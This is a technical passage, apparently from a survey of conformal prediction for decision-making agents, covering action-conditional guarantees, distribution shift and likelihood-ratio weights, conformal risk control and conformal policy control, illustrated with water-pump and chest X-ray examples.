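The caveat about how often an agent acts also applies to RAC, whose objective can make the problem worse. Suppose α is 0.1 and 80% of patients are certainly normal, while the other 20% are equally likely to have pneumonia or COVID-19. Ordering tests for the uncertain patients certifies a utility of 7 for them, so the average certificate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 9.4. If a policy instead gives them all antibiotics and certifies 10, the average certificate rises to 10, the highest possible. That certificate is wrong for half of the uncertain patients, but they make up only 10% of all patients, which α allows.

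For the uncertain patients, antibiotics are a worse choice than tests. Their average utility is 6.5 and their worst case is 3, compared with 7.5 and 7 for tests. Antibiotics score higher on the objective because it counts the promised utility in full, even where patients often receive less.

Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, require the certificate to hold for each action separately:

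> P( u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X), given that a(X) = a ) ≥ 1 − α for every action a.

This rules out the policy above, since half of the patients on antibiotics would get less than the promised 10. It also solves the problem with the pump agent. If the sets cover the outcome on at least 95% of the days when the agent raises the setting, at most 5% of its raises can go wrong, even if it rarely raises the setting.

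Calibrating separately within each action is hard because the sets determine the actions and the actions determine the groups, so the groups are not known in advance. Zhu and colleagues' algorithm, AC-RAC, replaces RAC's single weight on coverage with one weight per action. For each action, it scores each calibration case by the lowest weight at which the set would include the true outcome. It then searches for weights whose sets cover the required share of cases in every group that the weights produce. The algorithm builds on Gibbs and colleagues' method for overlapping groups.

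The theorem states that, under exchangeability, coverage is at least 1 − α for every action. Its proof groups cases by the action that the prices imply when the algorithm fits them with the new case's true label. The agent doesn't know that label, so it takes its action from the finished set. The exact guarantee depends on these two actions being the same. With many calibration cases they should seldom differ, because one label should hardly change the prices.

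On the X-rays at α = 0.05, the two methods compared as follows.

| | RAC | AC-RAC |
|---|---|---|
| Critical errors | 3.99% | 0.35% |
| Patients given no action | 30.94% | 4.87% |
| Patients sent for further tests | 68.38% | 91.31% |
| Patients put in quarantine | 0% | 2.72% |
| Coverage for one rare action | 87.1% | 92.7% |

Critical errors fell by a factor of more than ten. Zhu and colleagues describe the drawbacks as small, since the sets grew by about 4% on average and the worst-case utility was slightly lower. The middle rows show a bigger change, with more than nine in ten patients now sent for tests. Under these utilities, a hospital that tested everyone would make no critical errors, so much of the improvement comes from acting more cautiously. AC-RAC assigned quarantine to 115 of the 4,234 test patients, while RAC assigned it to none. AC-RAC's coverage for the rare action was higher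 than RAC's but still below the 95% target.

The theory is also weaker than RAC's. A set with coverage for each action always gives a policy with the required guarantee, but the best such policy may not come from any set. Zhu and colleagues describe an action that is excellent for a few easy cases and poor elsewhere. A freely chosen policy could reserve it for those cases, but the set-based method may use a safe default near the boundary because it must certify whatever group its sets create. The algorithm also requires a finite list of actions, and its guarantee is still an average over everyone who receives a given action.

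### Outcomes that depend on the action

A patient has the same condition whatever the doctor orders, so one set can serve for all the actions. But peak pressure depends on the pump setting, so *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) builds a separate set C(x, a) for each action a, containing the outcomes likely to follow if the agent takes that action. The paper then extends max-min to choose the action whose set has the best worst case.

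Separate coverage for each set does not justify this rule, because the agent picks the action whose set looks best, and a set may look best because it has missed. With ten actions, 90% sets and independent misses, at least one set misses 65% of the time. If the agent picked an action whose set had missed whenever there was one, the guaranteed floor would also fail 65% of the time. Dividing the miss rate among the actions fixes this. If each of the ten sets misses at most 1% of the time, all ten are correct at least 90% of the time, so the floor holds at least that often, whichever action the agent picks. Each set then needs at least 99 calibration cases instead of nine.

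Unanimity also becomes stricter if the status quo's result is uncertain. Nobody sees the same day under both pump settings, so the agent cannot compare the settings outcome by outcome. With a separate prediction set for each setting, it can only check that the alternative's worst result is at least as good as the status quo's best, which is the criterion Echenique and colleagues study. If each set misses the true result at most α/2 of the time, the probability that the agent acts and does worse is again at most α. However, the calibration cases for each setting come only from days when somebody chose that setting, and those days may be very different from the days when the agent would choose it now.

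## When the agent's choices change which cases it meets

Once an agent starts choosing the pump setting, its choices can make the old calibration data misleading. The agent may change which cases arise, so that raised days become common where they used to be rare. If nothing else changes, the old records still show correctly how each kind of case turns out, and the utility can often correct for the wrong proportions. The agent may also change how outcomes follow from a case. For instance, customers may respond to higher pressure by using more water, so that the same setting on the same kind of day gives a different peak. The old records then no longer describe how the system behaves.

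### How much coverage a shift can cost

Suppose the utility's operators used to raise the pumps on 10% of days, picked at random, and so raised them on nine of the 99 calibration days. A new policy proposes raising them on 50% of days, also picked at random. Each proposal must still pass the agent's check against the 10 bar limit. Each proposal counts as a new case whether or not the agent carries it out, so 90% coverage still means the agent raises the pumps and bursts a pipe on at most 10% of days.

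The old set, with its margin of 0.8 bar, covers the normal days but misses the raised ones, so its coverage falls from about 90% to about 50%.

The total variation distance (TV) between the old and new distributions, the largest change in the probability of any one event, is 0.4. Suppose an event A has probability a on normal days and b on raised days. Its overall probability was 0.9a + 0.1b and is now 0.5a + 0.5b, a change of 0.4(b − a). This change is largest when A is "today is a raised day", whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

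The distance limits the loss of coverage. Once the utility has calibrated, its threshold is fixed, and "the set misses" is an event that depends only on the new case. The probability of this event cannot differ between the two distributions by more than the distance between them. Averaging over calibration samples gives

> coverage under the new policy ≥ 1 − α − TV(old, new).

For the pumps, the bound is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, which equals the actual coverage, so no general bound based on this distance alone could be better. The proof also works if the agent picks its policy after looking at the calibration data, but the distance is then averaged over calibration samples.

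The bound is of little use when α is small. With a permitted miss rate of 0.5% and a distance of 0.4, it guarantees only that the miss rate is at most 40.5%. It can also be far too loose, because whether a new case is missed depends only on its error. If forecasts were equally accurate at both settings, the new policy would not reduce coverage, and the utility could show this by measuring the distance between the error distributions instead.

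Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a related bound for records in which every past case may come from a different distribution. The user gives each past case i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, without looking at the data, and the new case has weight 1. The threshold is the error at which the running total of weights, counted from the smallest error upwards, reaches a share 1 − α of the whole. Coverage is then at least

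> 1 − α − (w₁D₁ + … + wₙDₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1),

where Dᵢ is the total variation distance between the whole list of cases and the same list with case i and the new case swapped. If the cases are independent, Dᵢ is at most 2dᵢ − dᵢ², where dᵢ is the distance between the distributions of those two cases.

Suppose the utility had changed policy after day 50, so the other 49 calibration days come from the new policy. For each old day, d is 0.4, so D is at most 0.64. With equal weights, the loss of coverage is at most 50 × 0.64/100, or 32 percentage points. Giving the old days a weight of 0.1 lowers this bound to about 6 points. A weight of 0 removes the loss but discards half the data, which usually makes the sets wider.

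If all 99 days come from the old policy, this bound allows a loss of 63 points, compared with 40 for the simpler argument. But the bound makes no assumption about how the cases depend on one another, and the user needs only a rough idea of which past cases resemble the present. If nothing has changed, the weights don't reduce coverage. On records of electricity use in Australia, ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long period, while the weighted version stayed close to it.

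### Weighting cases by how common they have become

The utility knows both policies, so it can do better than a rough guess. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each past case a likelihood-ratio weight:

> w(x) = (probability of x under the new policy) / (probability of x under the old policy).

As before, x includes the action. Statisticians use "covariate shift" to mean that how often each x occurs changes, but the distribution of outcomes given x does not. A raised case gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and a normal one gets 0.5/0.9 = 5/9.

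The method rests on a modified rank argument. Imagine that somebody shuffles all 100 cases, the 99 past ones and the new one, and asks which is new. Under exchangeability, each is equally likely. Under the new policy, for case i to be the new one, the other 99 must have come from the old policy and case i from the new one. Compared with all 100 coming from the old policy, this multiplies the probability by w(xᵢ). The outcomes make no difference, because they are equally probable given x under both policies. Hence

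> P(case i is the new one, given the shuffled cases) = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ₊₁)).

If the shuffled cases include 90 normal and ten raised ones, the weights add up to 100. Each raised case has a 5% chance of being the new one, and each normal case has a chance of about 0.56%.

The new case's error is therefore a random draw from the 100 errors, with these probabilities. To cover the new case 90% of the time, the agent sorts the errors from smallest to largest and adds up their probabilities until the sum reaches 90%. It does not know the new error yet, so it treats that error as infinite, which can only make the set larger.

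When the policy proposes a raised setting, the 90 normal days contribute 90 × 5/9 = 50, the nine raised days contribute 45, and the new case contributes 5. The total is 100, so the agent needs 90, which it reaches at the eighth of the nine raised days, the day with the 98th smallest error overall. The threshold rises from 0.8 to 1.3 bar, the set around a forecast of 9.0 bar becomes 7.7 to 10.3 bar, and the agent refuses to raise the pumps.

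| Share of days on which the new policy proposes raising | Distance from the old policy | Coverage of the old set | Weight of a raised day | Weight of a normal day | Weighted set for a raised day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | about 90% | 1 | 1 | 8.2 to 9.8 bar |
| 50% | 0.4 | about 50% | 5 | 5/9 | 7.7 to 10.3 bar |
| 100% | 0.9 | about 0% | 10 | 0 | 7.6 to 10.4 bar |

The last row gives the same set as calibrating on the raised days alone, because normal days have no weight. The middle row restores 90% coverage only on average across normal and raised days. With nine raised days in the sample, a cutoff at the eighth smallest of their errors covers a new raised day with probability 8/10, so coverage is nearly complete on normal days but 80% on raised ones. A utility that is concerned only about raised days should use the last row's weights, even if it plans to raise the pumps half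 the time.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a target coverage of 90%. Ordinary split conformal prediction covered 90.2% of test cases when nothing had shifted, but only 82.2% when the researchers resampled the test cases to favour certain frequencies and wing conditions. Using the true weights raised coverage to 90.8%.

Coverage also varied more from one calibration sample to the next, because weighting leaves less usable data. By a common rule of thumb, the effective number of cases is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the pumps this is 95²/253, so the 99 weighted days count as about 36 unweighted ones. In the wing data, Tibshirani and colleagues found that the rule explained the extra variation almost exactly.

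### Where the weights come from

An agent's designers are unusually well placed to know the weights. If both policies face the same mix of demand, temperature and tank levels, the frequencies of those situations cancel, and the weight is the new policy's probability of choosing the action in that situation divided by the old policy's. The utility only needs to log those probabilities.

But the cancellation fails if today's setting affects how full the tanks are tomorrow, because the new policy then also changes the mix of situations, and the utility needs to know by how much. The records must also contain everything the operators used to choose a setting. Suppose they raised the pumps mainly on days when they knew a large factory would draw water, and nobody recorded the factory's plans. The days they raised the pumps would then have lower peaks than the days the agent raises them, even with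 the same recorded demand and temperature, and no weights based on the records could correct the difference.

When the policies are unknown, the user can estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, which requires no outcomes for the new cases. If the classifier gives a case probability p of being new, the case's weight is proportional to p/(1 − p), and the constant of proportionality cancels. In the wing data, coverage with estimated weights averaged 91.0% for each of two types of classifier. One type sometimes gave a case a probability of 1 of being new, which implies an infinite weight, so the researchers kept its probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99.

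The wing data had only five inputs, and the weights become harder to estimate with more. The theorem applies only to the true weights, so the guarantee does not hold when the estimates are poor, even if the data distribution has not shifted.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, allow for errors in the weights. Their "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee is also stricter, since it requires the set calibrated on the actual sample to meet the permitted miss rate with high probability. If the weights are known, they keep each past case with a probability proportional to its weight, which leaves an ordinary sample from the new distribution.

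For the pumps, this means keeping all nine raised days and each normal day with probability 1/9, which leaves about 19 days. To be 95% confident of a miss rate below 10%, the utility needs to keep at least 29, so it would have to start with about 145 days instead of 99.

When the weights are uncertain, Park and colleagues use an interval for each one and choose a threshold that works for every combination of weights in the intervals. This resembles the unanimity rule, but it covers possible shifts instead of models of the outcome. In nine tests on image recognition, their sets met the error limit every time, while existing methods did not.

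### Actions that the old policy rarely took

Weighting cannot make up for a lack of data about an action. Suppose the operators had raised the pumps on only 1% of days, so that the calibration data contain a single raised day, and the new policy still proposes raising them on half of all days. A raised case then has a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50, and a normal one about 0.5. The 99 past days have a total weight of about 99.5, and a new raised case adds another 50. The agent has to treat the new case's error as infinite, and that case has a third of the total weight. The past errors together make up only 67%, short of the required 90%, so the set has to contain every pressure.

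In general, the set is unbounded whenever the new case holds more than a share α of the total weight. Since past cases have an average weight of about 1, a finite set requires roughly

> n ≥ w(x) × (1/α − 1).

The number of past days needed is the earlier minimum sample size multiplied by the weight of the new case. At a miss rate of 0.005, a setting that has become five times as common needs about 995 past days instead of 199. If the old policy never used a setting, no finite number of days is enough.

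When the set is unbounded, the agent keeps the normal setting. This is cautious, but it can also keep the agent from ever learning what the alternative would do. If the agent never raises the pumps in some kind of situation, it never records the effect of raising them there, so its own data can never justify a finite set. Someone has to accept a few trials of raising the pumps in those situations to collect the missing data.

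Changing the policy gradually keeps the weights smaller. Moving from 1% to 5% of days gives raised cases a weight of 5, and the days collected at 5% can support a further increase. The utility should still weight for raised days alone when it checks a proposal.

### When past data determine the policy

So far the new policy has been fixed in advance. A learning agent chooses its policy by looking at the data, and the new case then depends on the past cases as well as having a different distribution. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this feedback covariate shift. It has three steps:

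1. The past cases are independent draws from one distribution.
2. These data determine a new distribution of x, for instance through a predictor trained on them.
3. The new x comes from that distribution, and its outcome follows from x in the same way as before.

Ordinary weights are no longer correct, because the shuffling argument assumed that the new policy would have been the same whichever case was the new one. If case i had come last, the agent would have learned from the other n cases, and it might have adopted a different policy. The correct weight is

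> (probability of xᵢ under the policy that the other n cases would have produced) / (probability of xᵢ under the old policy).

Suppose the pump agent adopted its 50% policy only because no past error exceeded 1.5 bar, and would otherwise have stayed at 10%. Today's forecast is 9.0 bar, and the agent must decide whether today's set should include a peak of 10.6 bar, which would mean an error of 1.6 bar. If today had been among the past cases and day i had come last, the agent would have stayed at 10% because its past data would have included this error. Every past day therefore gets a weight of 1 for this candidate, instead of 5 or 5/9. Today's weight is still 5, because the 99 real past days led to the 50% policy.

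With these weights, Fannjiang and colleagues prove that full conformal prediction has coverage of at least 1 − α. The new policy may depend on the data in any way that ignores their order, as long as it picks only x values that the old policy could have picked. But the weights differ for every past case and every candidate outcome, so the agent may have to retrain its predictor for each combination. With 71 candidate pressures and 100 cases, that is 7,100 predictors. For some simple predictors, including one form of linear regression, a shortcut reduces the number to 100.

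Splitting the data avoids the problem. If the agent chooses its policy using only the training data, the policy is fixed with respect to the calibration data, and ordinary weights are correct again. For the pumps, the rule that proposes a setting must not depend on the calibration errors. The check that follows can use them freely, because the guarantee covers every proposal, including those the agent rejects.

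Fannjiang and colleagues had protein design in mind, where designers use a model trained on measured proteins to propose new ones. The designers choose the rule for proposing proteins and often know how the original ones were generated, so they can compute the weights exactly. One data set contained brightness measurements for all 8,192 combinations of 13 differences between two fluorescent proteins. In each of 2,000 trials, the researchers trained a model on 96, 192 or 384 of these proteins and drew a new one, favouring those with high predicted brightness.

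For the blue proteins, coverage was close to the 90% target in every setting and never above 92.4%, so the sets were hardly larger than necessary. The sets widened as the design rule favoured bright predictions more strongly. With 96 training proteins and a strong preference, many sets contained the whole range of brightness. Ordinary weights, which have no guarantee here, often gave larger sets than the correct weights did.

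A second experiment used a neural network, split data and 10,000 calibration cases to design parts of a virus shell used in gene therapy. Coverage was again very close to 90%. Under the most aggressive design rule, however, over 17% of the suggested sequences had sets of infinite size, which met the guarantee only because they excluded no values. Under the milder rules, almost no sequences had infinite sets.

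### Conformal prediction for any joint distribution

Fannjiang and colleagues cover a single change of policy. An agent that keeps learning adds each new case to its data, updates its policy and chooses the next case. Prinster and colleagues call this multistep feedback covariate shift. The first n cases are independent, and after that the distribution of each new x may depend on all the earlier data, including the cases the agent chose. The distribution of the outcome given x stays the same throughout.

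They reached this setting through a much more general theorem, which covers any joint distribution that has a probability density. Write f for the joint density of all n + 1 cases in order. Given the shuffled cases, the probability that case i came last is

> (sum of f over all orderings that end with case i) / (sum of f over all orderings).

This is the definition of conditional probability. The agent uses these probabilities as weights, treats the new error as infinite and finds the threshold as before. The resulting set has coverage of at least 1 − α, by the same argument as for likelihood-ratio weights. If the cases are exchangeable, f is the same for every ordering, so each case gets a weight of 1/(n + 1). If they are independent and only the last has a different distribution of x, the formula gives likelihood-ratio weights. Prinster and colleagues say that the 2019 paper by Tibshirani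 and colleagues, read closely, already implies the theorem, although it does not state it.

A two-day example shows how the formula handles an agent that reacts to its own results. On the first day, the agent raises the pumps with probability 10%. On the second, it raises them with probability 50% if the first day's error was small and 10% if it was large. We know that on one day the agent kept the pumps at normal and the error was small, and on the other it raised them and the error was large, but we don't know which day came first.

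If the normal day came first, the agent's two choices had probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If the raised day came first, they had probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The probabilities of the errors given the settings are the same in both orders, so they cancel. The probability that the second day was the raised one is therefore 0.45/0.54 = 5/6, whereas ordinary conformal prediction would use 1/2.

### What the theorem costs

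The theorem has two limitations. First, the designer has to know f, up to factors that are the same for every ordering. In the general case this defeats the purpose, because a designer who knew the whole joint distribution could compute the next outcome's distribution directly and would not need calibration data. Feedback covariate shift is the useful exception because, as in the two-day example, everything unknown about outcomes cancels and only the agent's own choice probabilities remain. "Any data distribution" therefore means that valid weights exist for each distribution, not that one procedure works for all of them.

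The second drawback is the amount of computation. There are (n + 1)! ways to order n + 1 cases, and for 100 cases that number has 158 digits. Under multistep feedback, if the starting cases are independent and the agent's learning ignores the order of its data, the work after t steps grows only with the product (n + 1)(n + 2)…(n + t). Starting from 99 days, the first step has 100 terms and the second about 10,000, but the fifth has 11 billion.

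Prinster and colleagues therefore approximate the weights using only the last few choices. With 16 initial calibration cases, computing the weights took about 1.6 milliseconds when looking back three steps and about 14 seconds when looking back six. The exact guarantee no longer applies to these truncated weights, so the support for them comes from experiments.

### Experiments with agents that choose their own data

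In the first experiments, an agent designed fluorescent proteins one at a time and learned from each result. In each of 1,000 repetitions, it began with 32 measured proteins and made five designs. The coverage target was 90%. Looking back two steps was enough to keep average coverage above the target at all five designs, for both blue and red proteins. Average coverage fell below 90% with ordinary conformal prediction, and also with the one-step method of Fannjiang and colleagues in the middle of the sequence, where the multistep sets were wider.

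With a neural network and ten designs, the agent had to look back three or four steps to keep coverage at the target level. Some of its prediction sets were infinite, which Prinster and colleagues take as a sign that the design rule was too aggressive.

They also tested active learning, where the agent asks for the outcomes of the cases it is least sure about. On four data sets, covering wing noise, crime, medical spending and blog comments, the agent started with only 16 calibration cases and chose 70 more one by one. The three-step weights kept average coverage at the 90% target throughout, while the rival methods did not. The prediction sets also narrowed as data accumulated, so the method did not maintain coverage just by making them larger.

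These results are averages over hundreds of repetitions with a known choice rule, and the theory's guarantee also applies to such averages. The agent drew every case at random, with probabilities it could compute. An agent that always took the most promising option would never choose the others, so its choices would provide no evidence about them.

Prinster and colleagues write that "to control is to change, but statistics requires consistency." In practice, they limit how strongly the agent may favour any one case. At each step, they set the highest cap on its preferences that keeps the new case's share of the total weight below α, looking back one step. When the cap binds, the agent spreads its choices more evenly. The same likelihood ratios can guide the choice of a whole policy, as in conformal policy control.

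In the active-learning experiments, the cap eliminated infinite sets over all 70 steps without reducing coverage. The agent had to be most cautious early on, and the cap loosened as the agent gathered data. On some data sets its predictions improved more slowly at first, but for most of them the final accuracy was about the same as without the cap.

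## Limiting expected harm: conformal risk control and conformal policy control

Coverage reflects how often misses happen but not how much harm they do. A peak just above the prediction set and a peak far above it each count as one miss, though the first may only open a relief valve and the second may burst a pipe. Conformal risk control limits the expected loss instead of the frequency of misses. A newer method, conformal policy control, applies the same idea to the agent's policy, using calibration data to determine how far the agent may move from a policy its designers already trust.

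### From misses to losses

Suppose a parameter λ sets the size of the prediction set, and a larger λ gives a larger set. For the pumps, λ could be the margin around the forecast. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, allow any loss that never exceeds some number B and never rises as λ grows. The user chooses α, which is now the highest acceptable expected loss, and the largest λ must keep every loss at or below α. The method picks the smallest λ for which

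> (n/(n + 1)) × (average loss on the calibration cases) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

If no λ meets this condition, the method uses the largest λ. The expected loss on a new case is then at most α, as long as that case is exchangeable with the calibration cases.

The term B/(n + 1) accounts for the new case's unknown loss by assuming it equals the maximum, B. With 99 calibration cases, B = 1 and α = 0.05, the condition is 0.99 × average + 0.01 ≤ 0.05, so the average calibration loss can be at most about 0.040.

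The proof compares the chosen λ with λ*, the smallest λ at which the average of all n + 1 losses, including the new case's unknown loss, is at most α. The method uses the largest possible loss for the new case, so the chosen λ is never below λ*. Since a larger λ cannot raise the loss, the new case's loss is no higher at the chosen λ than at λ*. The value of λ* is the same whichever of the n + 1 cases is the new one, and by exchangeability the new case is equally likely to be any of them. Its expected loss at λ* is therefore the average of the n + 1 losses, which is at most α.

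Ordinary conformal prediction is the special case where the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. In the numerical example, an average loss of 0.040 allows four misses in 99 cases. The smallest margin with at most four misses is the 95th smallest error. The earlier formula gives the same margin, since k = ⌈100 × 0.95⌉ = 95.

### Misses that differ in cost

Now suppose a peak up to 0.3 bar above the 10 bar limit only opens a relief valve, which costs a tenth as much as a burst, and pipes burst only at higher pressures. On the nine raised days among the utility's 99, the forecasts were too low by 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 bar. The utility sets the loss at 0 if the peak is no higher than the top of the set, 0.1 if it is up to 0.3 bar above the top, and 1 if it is further above.

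With α = 0.05, the losses over the 99 days may total at most 4. At a margin of 0.8 bar, three days have a loss of 1 and six have a loss of 0.1, for a total of 3.6. At any smaller margin, the two days with an error of 1.1 also count as severe and the total passes 4, so the margin is 0.8 bar. If every miss counted as 1, the same α would require a margin of 1.1 bar. Around a forecast of 9.0 bar, the two sets reach 9.8 and 10.1 bar, so the agent raises the pumps with the 0.8 bar margin but keeps the normal setting with the 1.1 bar margin.

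The guarantee also applies to the agent's decisions. The agent raises the pumps only when the top of the set is at or below 10 bar, so on those days the peak can't exceed the limit by more than it exceeds the top of the set. The expected cost of the agent's raises is therefore at most 5% of the cost of a burst. Like coverage, this is an average over all days, including days when the agent does nothing.

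Unlike value at risk, the method accounts for the size of rare losses, so it needs more data. The condition can hold only if B/(n + 1) is at most α, so the utility needs at least B/α − 1 cases. To keep the expected loss at most 0.05 when a burst causes a loss of 19, it needs at least 379 days of data. If a burst causes a loss of 1,900, it needs at least 37,999 days, or about 104 years.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with graded losses, each over 1,000 random splits of the data.

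| Task | Loss | Limit on expected loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining polyps in images of the gut | Share of the polyp's pixels missed | 0.10 | 0.0987 |
| Listing the objects in a photograph | Share of the objects missed | 0.10 | 0.0996 |
| Placing an image in a tree of categories | Scaled distance from the right branch | 0.05 | 0.0499 |
| Answering factual questions | 1 minus the best answer's word overlap with a correct one | 0.30 | 0.2996 |

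Coverage would be a poor goal for polyps, since an outline missing a single pixel would count as a complete failure. The averages are close to their limits because the method isn't very conservative. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for independent cases and losses without shared jumps, the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1).

A changing distribution also causes problems for risk control, and likelihood-ratio weights work as they do for coverage. For other changes, *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues, 2023) extends the relevance weights of Barber and colleagues from coverage to losses. The possible increase in expected loss is the possible drop in coverage multiplied by the range of the loss. A shift with a distance of 0.4 can lower coverage by 40 percentage points and raise an expected loss on a scale from 0 to 20 by 8 units.

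### Losses that rise with the size of the set

Many losses that an agent cares about can rise as λ grows. If the loss includes missed opportunities, a larger set can increase it by keeping the agent from acting. The share of actions that go wrong can also rise, because a more cautious agent may give up more good actions than bad ones.

The next table adapts a counterexample from *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026). It shows the losses of three cases at four values of λ.

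| | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case P | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Case Q | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Case R | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Two of the cases are calibration data, and the third is new. With B = 1 and α = 2/3, the two calibration losses must total at most 1.

- If P is new, Q and R add up to 1 at λ = 1. The method picks λ = 1, where P has a loss of 1.
- If Q is new, P and R add up to 1.5 at λ = 1 and 0.5 at λ = 2. The method picks λ = 2, where Q has a loss of 1.
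- If R is new, P and Q add up to 1.5 at both λ = 1 and λ = 2, and to 0 at λ = 3. The method picks λ = 3, where R has a loss of 1.

The new case always has a loss of 1, although the user permitted an average of 2/3. Someone who saw all three cases would pick λ = 1, where the average is exactly 2/3. When Q is new, the method picks a larger λ, as in the proof, but Q's loss rises from 0.5 to 1 instead of falling.

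Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B. They fix this by replacing each loss with the highest value it takes at that λ or any larger one, so the loss never rises as λ grows. In the table, the method would then pick λ = 3 whichever case is new. This restores the guarantee but can be very conservative: the expected loss would be 1/3, half of what the user permitted. They left open whether a less conservative version had a guarantee for finite samples.

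### Stability in place of monotonicity

Prinster and colleagues answer that question with a condition on how much the chosen λ depends on any single case. Their method starts at the largest, safest λ and moves down, stopping before the first value that fails the calibration condition. Standard risk control selects the smallest λ that meets the calibration condition, even if larger values fail it, so it can choose an isolated value where the calibration losses happen to be low.

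The direction of the search isn't enough by itself. In the table above, searching from the safe end gives the same three choices and the same loss of 1. The theorem therefore adds two conditions: the loss changes by at most K when λ changes by one unit, and swapping one case for another moves the chosen λ by at most ε on average. Then

> expected loss ≤ α + Kε.

In the table, a swap can move λ by one or two units, so the bound gives little protection. With many calibration cases and smooth losses, ε is usually small. A user who knows K can also calibrate at a stricter level to bring the bound back down to α.

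At about the same time, Angelopoulos (2026) proved a related result in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*. The theorem compares the actual method, which must choose λ without seeing the new case, with a reference method that sees all n + 1 cases. If not seeing the new case raises the expected loss by at most s, and the reference method keeps the expected loss at or below α − s, then the actual method keeps it at or below α. For losses that never rise with λ, s is 0 and the result reduces to ordinary conformal risk control.

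The size of s depends on the loss. For arbitrary losses between 0 and 1, with independent cases and a setting that is always harmless, Angelopoulos proves a bound on s that shrinks roughly like 1/√n. With 1,000 cases and 101 candidate settings, the bound is about 0.075, which is larger than an α of 0.05. For smooth losses whose average crosses α steeply, the bound shrinks like 1/n.

One application limits bad actions as a share of all actions, whereas the guarantees for cautious agents limit them only as a share of all occasions, including those when the agent abstains. Suppose the agent acts only when its confidence is above a threshold, and the loss is 0 if it acts and is right, 1 if it acts and is wrong, and α if it abstains. The expected loss is at most α exactly when the share of the agent's actions that go wrong is at most α. This loss is not monotone, since a stricter threshold can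 turn a correct action, with a loss of 0, into an abstention, with a loss of α.

Angelopoulos tried this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 1,000 calibration images. The classifier had to be right on 90% of the images it chose to label. Resampling the calibration data gave an estimate of 0.006 for s. Accuracy was slightly below 90% without a correction and slightly above with one. No theorem yet guarantees that this way of estimating s is reliable.

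The correction also matters more for an agent that rarely acts. Angelopoulos states the limit on the error rate among actions as α + s, but the derivation supports only α + s/P(the agent acts). If the agent acts 5% of the time, an s of 0.006 raises the limit by 12 percentage points.

### False claims in medical answers

Prinster and colleagues tested their search on GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions. GPT-4o had split the answers into separate claims, each with a confidence score. The method removes claims below a confidence threshold, and the loss is the share of the remaining claims that are false.

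The share of kept claims that are false can rise with the threshold. Suppose an answer contains a false claim with a confidence of 0.9 and two true ones with confidences of 0.8 and 0.7. If all three are kept, a third of the claims are false. A threshold of 0.75 removes one true claim, so half of the remaining claims are false, and a threshold of 0.85 leaves only the false claim.

The researchers tried 20 limits, from 0.5% to 10%, and averaged the results over 25 random splits of the data. The average share of false claims never exceeded the limit. The method also kept at least as many true claims as two other methods, and often many more. One of these used the highest-value remedy described above. The other, Learn Then Test, is designed to give a stronger guarantee that holds with high probability for the actual calibration sample. GPT-3.5-Turbo also judged which claims were false, by comparing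 them with reference answers, so the guarantee applies to that model's judgments, which may differ from what is medically true.

### Why prediction sets cannot pick the policy

So far, λ has affected the loss by changing the set or the filter. But the harm from raising the pumps on a given day doesn't depend on the size of any set. To limit such harm, the agent has to change how often it raises the pumps, which means choosing a policy.

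Suppose we use past data to estimate the risk of many candidate policies, or to build prediction sets for each, and pick the most ambitious policy that looks safe. This selection favours policies whose risk estimates are too low by chance, even if each estimate would be sound for a policy fixed in advance. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

Suppose 20 candidate policies each cause harm 10% of the time, the limit is 5%, and a policy passes if it caused harm in at most four of 99 test cases. Each policy has only about a 2.5% chance of passing, but if the tests are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes. An agent that adopts a passing policy causes harm at twice the permitted rate.

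The weights for feedback covariate shift don't solve this problem by themselves, because computing them requires knowing the policy that each possible data set would have produced. If the agent picks its policy by looking at the prediction sets, the policy depends on the sets, the sets on the weights, and the weights on the policy. Prinster and colleagues therefore make the choice of policy part of the calibration.

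### Conformal policy control

The method needs a safe policy π₀, whose expected loss is at most α, and an optimized policy π, which may come from any training procedure. It mixes the two by capping their ratio at a number β:

> constrained probability of action a in situation x ∝ min( π(a | x), β × π₀(a | x) ).

The symbol ∝ means the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. When β is very small, the cap applies to every action and the result is the safe policy. When β is large, the cap never applies and the result is the optimized policy. The agent chooses β as follows.

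1. Collect cases and their losses under the safe policy, and set some aside for calibration.
2. Starting from the smallest β, compute the constrained policy and give each past case a likelihood-ratio weight for it.
3. Estimate the risk as the weighted average of the past losses, plus a new case with the worst loss, B, and the largest weight it could have.
4. Increase β until the estimate first exceeds α, and use the last value before that.

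If even the smallest β fails, the agent uses the safe policy.

Suppose the safe policy raises the pumps on a random 10% of days. Over 999 days it raised them 99 times. One of those 99 days ended in a burst, and none of the other 900 days did. The optimized policy raises them on half of all days, and the utility permits bursts on at most 0.5% of days. The loss is 1 for a burst and 0 otherwise.

| Cap β | Share of days on which the agent raises the pumps | Estimated risk |
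|---|---|---|
| 5/9 or less | 10% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 0.33% |
| 5/3 | 25% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 0.75% |
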